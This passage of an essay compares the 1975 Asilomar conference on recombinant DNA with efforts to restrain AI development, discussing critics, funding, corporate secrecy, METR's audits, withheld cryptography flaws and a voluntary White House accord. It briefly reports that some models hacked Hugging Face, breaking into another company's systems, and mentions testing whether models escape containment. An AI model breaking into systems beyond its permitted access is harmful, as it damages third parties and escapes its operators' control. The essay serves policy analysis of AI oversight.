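The organisers and their best-known critics agree that the narrow agenda made consensus possible, but the critics think it left out too much. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), a history of the controversy, objected that the organisers had excluded deliberate misuse, commercial applications and human genetic engineering. Grace quotes his complaint that the organisers thought mainly about experiments scientists already wanted to do.

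Krimsky also criticised the guest list. Most participants came from fields that would gain from the research, few came from the health sciences, and nobody represented environmental interests. He thought the organisers could have asked medical and environmental bodies to nominate people, or invited papers from anyone who had studied the risks. He believed they did neither for fear of losing control of the issues.

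Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who also wrote *CRISPR Democracy*, made a similar case in a 2015 Guardian article, *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium*. They named three concerns that the Asilomar meeting had set aside: the release of engineered organisms into the environment, biosecurity, and the ethics of engineering people. They wrote that the public was still struggling with exactly these issues decades later. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the meeting had dealt with "the means, not the ends".

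The narrow agenda may also have changed what other people talked about. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a 2025 history of the debates in Germany and the United States, gives some evidence of this. In the early 1970s Americans had argued about whether anyone should engineer human beings. By its account, that question gave way between 1975 and 1977 to arguments about escaped microbes, regulation and the freedom of research. Shortly before the conference Kenneth Quade, a citizen of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to remind Berg that scientists themselves had urged the public to start discussing the moral and political side, which the organisers had already decided to leave out.

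Hurlbut returned to the subject just before the fiftieth anniversary, arguing in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that scientific self-regulation wins public acquiescence in the short run but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust". Berg claimed the opposite, that the scientists gained the public's trust. Hurlbut's claim is difficult to test because people have had many other reasons to distrust biotechnology since 1975, including companies' behaviour.

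Berg and Singer replied that the organisers had left out the ethical and legal questions on purpose, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were speculative and "certainly not imminent". Berg added in 2004 that the organisers had expected people to deal with those issues once they were close enough to assess.

This reply is strongest for human gene alteration, since usable tools were still decades away. It is much weaker for commerce, because Stanford had already filed its patent application and human insulin made in bacteria entered clinical trials in 1980. It fails for weapons, because the Soviet programme had already begun. The organisers could not have known that, and Berg told Grace that they felt they had no control over germ warfare anyway. But they were wrong to assume that they could leave all three subjects until later.

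Krimsky's deeper objection would apply even to a meeting confined to safety. He argued that when the science is so uncertain, values and self-interest affect the estimates of risk. Someone has to decide, for example, whether worried people must show that a hazard is plausible or researchers must show that their work is safe. Krimsky found that the leading scientists mostly put the burden of proof on the people who were worried. Robert Pollack, who had telephoned Berg in 1971, said that "a shade comes over your eyes" when a problem affects your own work, and that he was free to worry because he did not need the technique.

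Baltimore's distinction between safety and morality is blurred, but it is still useful because researchers can often find out whether a strain survives outside the laboratory, and the results change people's minds. Deciding how much risk to accept, however, is a value judgement, and the people at Asilomar made it for the laboratories' neighbours, who were not there.

### The anniversary meeting of February 2025

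Fifty years after the original meeting, a much wider group met at Asilomar. According to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the historian Luis Campos of Rice University and the bioengineer Drew Endy of Stanford brought together 300 people from six continents for four days, with support from the Science History Institute in Philadelphia. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, describes a meeting designed to answer the criticisms of 1975. The participants included artists, officials, journalists, and people from industry and civil society, and there was a dance about CRISPR. Many participants were early in their careers, and ISAAA AfriCenter notes that Africans took part, which they had not done in 1975.

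The wider group agreed on less. Participants reaffirmed that nobody should use biology as a weapon, but they reached no consensus on several kinds of research, including work on dangerous pathogens. Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns against risky virus research, dismissed the statement on weapons as easy and accused the participants of avoiding the difficult subject. An attendee writing for the NC State GES Center was much more positive about the meeting but also said what emerged "was not consensus".

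Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) suggests another way to judge the two meetings, which is as performances. On this view, the scientists of 1975 took responsibility partly by talking about it in front of witnesses, and the participants of 2025 gave a different kind of performance. This may be the fairer comparison, because the 2025 meeting had no moratorium to end and no noon deadline.

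The failure over pathogens is therefore only a rough test, but it counts somewhat against Baltimore's guess about virus research. The danger of a modified virus is at least partly a technical question, yet a meeting with many experts could not agree on what to do. Perhaps a smaller meeting of virologists with a narrow agenda could have agreed, but it would have faced the same complaint that critics made about 1975, that the people who wanted to do the experiments were judging the risk to everyone else. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan virologist, told Michigan Public (2025) that he doubted a meeting like the first could happen again, and that he wanted people other than researchers to have a say too.

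## What their conditions imply for AI

Berg died in February 2023, a month before an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Singer and Baltimore were still alive when the letter came out. None of the three appears to have commented publicly on pausing AI, though a remark could still turn up. Baltimore's interviews for the Caltech Heritage Project's *David Baltimore, Biologist, Nobelist, President Emeritus* alone run to more than thirty hours, most of them recorded in 2022.

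Journalists who cite Berg on AI, as Quartz did a few months after his death, are applying what he wrote about biology in 2008. Any implication for AI drawn from the organisers' conditions is therefore an inference, and the organisers might have rejected it.

### Grace's comparison of 2015

Katja Grace studied Asilomar to find out whether efforts to prevent disasters from AI were unrealistically ambitious. After talking to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, she picked six features that made such efforts look unpromising. If Asilomar had shared them and still succeeded, AI safety work would look less hopeless.

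| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI, as Grace saw it in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel risk | Partly: new organisms, but familiar kinds of disease | More so: for example, government by non-humans |
| Little concern among top scientists | No: leading biologists raised the alarm | Yes: AI researchers rarely led the work on risk |
| Complicated prediction | Yes: speculative, and across several disciplines | Yes, to a similar degree |
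| Precautions useful only if the danger is real | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Mixed |
| Few chances to learn from mistakes | Yes: nobody can recall an escaped microbe | Yes |
| Action fifteen or more years ahead | No: the experiments were ready to go | Yes, for most of the work |

Grace thought the two cases differed most in timing, but also clearly in how many top scientists were worried. MIRI, which published her study, cautioned that nobody had independently vetted its conclusions.

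Neither of those differences has lasted. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the world's best-known computer scientists, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, whom Witt (2025) described in *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* as the most-cited living researcher in any discipline, told Witt that he had trouble sleeping. Many AI researchers remain unworried, but Watson and Cohen were also unworried in 1975.

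The dangers are also no longer fifteen years away. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

Grace's view of feedback may also need revising. AI companies can watch a model misbehave in a test, or in a breach that does limited harm, and then change it, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had no escaped microbe to study. But small failures won't help if the first large one is irreversible.

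In these respects AI now resembles recombinant DNA more closely than it did in 2015. But Grace's six features describe only the danger and the response to it. Berg and Baltimore cared at least as much about who did the research and who paid for it, and in those respects AI is not much like recombinant DNA.

### Who does the research

Berg thought his colleagues could speak up because most of them worked in public institutions. Most AI scientists work for private companies, as Quartz points out, and a handful of firms lead the field. In the 1970s companies had to learn gene splicing from university departments such as Berg's. Today frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have unreleased models that university researchers can study only with the company's permission.

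Rogers (2023), a journalist who covered the 1975 meeting for *Rolling Stone*, thought this made AI the harder problem. He counted hundreds of AI companies, from tiny start-ups to multinationals, "none as easily regulated as academic institutions". The British astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace quotes, made a similar point about science in general in 2003. He thought a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach than in 1975 because the scientific community was larger and commercial pressure had intensified competition.

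The size of the field may be less of an obstacle than Rees and Rogers thought. Hundreds of companies use or adapt AI, but only a few can build the most powerful models, and their chief executives would fit around one table. Berg, by contrast, had to persuade laboratories all over the world.

A pause is harder to agree on in AI because a chief executive who pauses may lose the company's position to a rival who doesn't, while a biologist who paused in 1974 lost some months and perhaps a discovery. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who helped lead the 2023 campaign for a pause, said afterwards that many corporate leaders privately wanted one but that no company could pause alone. Six months after the letter calling for the pause, Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, found that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI.

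### Who pays for it

Most biologists in the 1970s depended on NIH funding, so losing it put them in serious trouble. AI developers get their money from investors, lenders and customers, none of whom could alone impose safety rules on the whole field.

The missing funder matters more for long-term rules than for a short halt. Grace points out that scientists observed the 1974 moratorium even though nobody enforced it. But journals and the National Academy of Sciences had helped organise it, and biologists needed the good opinion of both. An AI company can profit from a model without publishing a paper about it.

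The sums involved have grown as well. In October 1980 Genentech raised about $35 million in its first public share sale. In November 2026 the news agency Xinhua reported that Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers depend on, had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter. That is about $53 million an hour. A share sale and quarterly revenue are different measures, and these figures aren't adjusted for inflation, but the gap is too large for either to matter much.

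Companies have also already committed to much of the spending. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. Grants continued to cover biologists' costs during the moratorium, but a company with debts and fixed contracts must keep paying them even if it stops training new models, so a long pause could threaten its survival.

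Biology attracted commercial money too, and the US government encouraged it. In 1980 Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which, as South Seattle Emerald notes, explicitly encouraged federally funded researchers to patent and license their discoveries. But by then the NIH guidelines had been in force for four years. In AI, the money came before any comparable rules, which is the order Berg warned about.

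### Finding a question that experts could settle

The 1974 letter named two types of experiment, and a biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was one of them. The 2023 letter set its limit at systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, a test that is much harder to apply because a model can be better at some tasks and worse at others. It also covered the main product of an industry, whereas the biologists could carry on with most of their work.

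Conferences have not yet produced a better line. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter, held a meeting on AI at Asilomar. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how leaders from universities and industry looked for a shared vision. They adopted 23 principles. Jack Stilgoe, in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, thought the meeting was more inclusive than the 1975 one but that its principles were weak and speculative. The participants had no moratorium to end, and no funder was waiting to turn their answer into rules.

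Some questions about AI are narrow enough for the organisers' method. Experts can test whether a model escapes from a closed computer system or helps a novice make a weapon, and could match precautions to the results. Other questions are about values, such as how much unemployment a country should accept in return for faster growth. Rogers noticed that the 1974 and 2023 letters both began with a fairly specific fear and soon became proxies for political, social and even spiritual worries.

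The organisers in 1975 also kept weapons and commerce off the agenda, which would be harder to do with AI. If a model finds a flaw in an encryption system, spies can exploit the flaw at once, and the company that built the model may plan to sell it within months.

Even a well-defined technical question might not lead to adequate precautions. Grace gives an example in which dangerous organisms escape about once a month and strict procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. Asilomar-style containment therefore suits dangers that do limited damage each time. Whether it suits AI depends on how bad the worst failure could be, which AI researchers dispute.

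Rogers was fairly relaxed about that. He argued in 2023 that an AI would have to be conscious to cause extinction, and that consciousness would prove as unexpectedly complicated as the genome had. The Hugging Face incident weakens this argument, because the models broke into another company's systems whether or not they were conscious.

### Evidence that only the company can see

The biologists' fears faded because researchers could test the bacteria and publish what they found. The comparable evidence about AI is mostly inside companies.

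In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. AI that improves AI could shorten the time people have to notice a danger. METR had access to internal data and published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this would protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

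Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the central estimate as progress at roughly twice its earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. A reader outside the company can do little to narrow that range.

Anthropic's own reports have been an imperfect substitute. METR thought the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and criticised, among other things, the size and wording of a staff survey on how people used the models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more favourable to the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

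Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. It told METR privately that its central estimate was just under a doubling, and that the true figure might plausibly be higher than that. The difference is small, but Anthropic used this number to judge the danger it posed.

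Anthropic's reason for secrecy is partly a good one. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing how to speed it up would make everyone less safe. It would also help Anthropic's competitors, and an outsider cannot tell how much each reason mattered. Anthropic gave METR access and allowed it to disclose that there were removals. That is more scrutiny than most biologists faced in 1975, but it's a poor basis for a public debate about the evidence.

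Secrecy also makes it harder to win trust the way Berg described. He told Grace that the reporters in the room had kept Asilomar from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists". Hinton, like the biologists, had something to lose by speaking up, which may have made him more believable. But he gave up his job first, so he no longer had a say in what Google did when he gave his warning.

### Restraint by AI companies in 2026

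Companies have nevertheless held models back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. In June Epoch AI, a research group, judged that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. That month Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

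This roughly follows the Asilomar model, but one company decided all of it, and the delay before general release lasted about two months.

Cryptography is a better example because two rivals acted together. In July 2026 Anthropic openly described how Mythos Preview had helped find attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. It could do so because the attacks affected no system in use. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they promptly reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. They plan to move their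 own systems to newer standards by the middle of 2027.

So the companies disclosed less when the danger was greater, much as the biologists tightened containment as the estimated risk rose. Deciding what to disclose also resembles the one case where Baltimore thought another Asilomar might help, deciding what virus research to publish.

But withholding a method costs a company little. Rivals can't copy it, customers lose nothing, and an attack on the internet would have hurt both companies badly. The 1974 signatories stopped experiments they wanted to do. The nearest equivalent would be for a developer to stop training a model it expected to profit from, while competitors watched. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down, which is consistent with Tegmark's view that nobody can afford to slow down alone.

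### Could the White House accord do the NIH's job?

On 29 September 2026 AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI), a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

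The accord could give the leading AI firms a common set of rules, which they have lacked. Companies in the 1970s followed the NIH guidelines although nobody forced them to, and AI firms may do the same with the accord.

But the NIH could cut off a researcher's funding. Under a voluntary accord, the government can embarrass a company that fails an audit or threaten it with legislation, but failing the audit carries no comparable penalty in itself. The auditors will also depend on the companies that hire them. METR's experience suggests that auditors' rights to see and publish evidence will matter as much as their independence. If they can publish only a verdict, the public has to take it on trust.

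The government could gain leverage like the NIH's by requiring companies to pass an audit to get something they need. Federal contracts are one candidate, but advanced chips would be a stronger one, because every frontier AI developer needs them and the largest supplier is already among the six companies. Congress would probably have to pass a law for that, and the arrangement would then no longer be the voluntary one that the organisers of Asilomar wanted.

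### Law or pressure

One reading of this evidence is that a voluntary pause cannot work while companies dominate AI, so governments must impose limits by law. The *Common Dreams* article argues that public institutions should govern the technology through defined procedures, independent monitoring and enforceable liability. It also argues that a stock market listing would give Anthropic another reason to resist a pause. A law would also help an executive who wants to slow down but fears being the only one, because it would restrict competitors too.

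Baltimore's objection that laws are very hard to undo has some force for AI. If AI is advancing at twice its earlier rate, even the yearly review that Singer recommended for the NIH guidelines could be too slow. A national law would also leave foreign developers free to continue, and Anthropic and OpenAI stressed in December that American laboratories are not the only ones. But voluntary rules among American companies wouldn't bind foreign developers either.

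The other reading is that liability, reputation and government pressure can restrain AI companies as they restrained biotechnology firms. Asilomar supports this reading more than its admirers tend to admit, because the threat of lawsuits and legislation helped produce the agreement. The restraint over cryptography also supports it. Mowshowitz, who is very pessimistic about where AI research is heading, still lists the possibility that "the labs could choose to stop".

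The biotechnology precedent is weaker than it looks, though. The hazard turned out to be small, and nobody asked Genentech to give up the product it depended on. Neighbours could also picket a biotechnology plant, whereas people harmed by a misused AI model may live anywhere and never learn which model was used.

Pressure seems able to make AI companies delay a release or keep a dangerous method secret. It has not yet made them stop training more powerful models, and with so much money at stake, it probably could not do so without a law. The most likely voluntary halt would be narrow, like the one in 1974. The few leading developers would all stop one clearly defined kind of work at the same time, for a fixed period, and let outsiders check that they had stopped.
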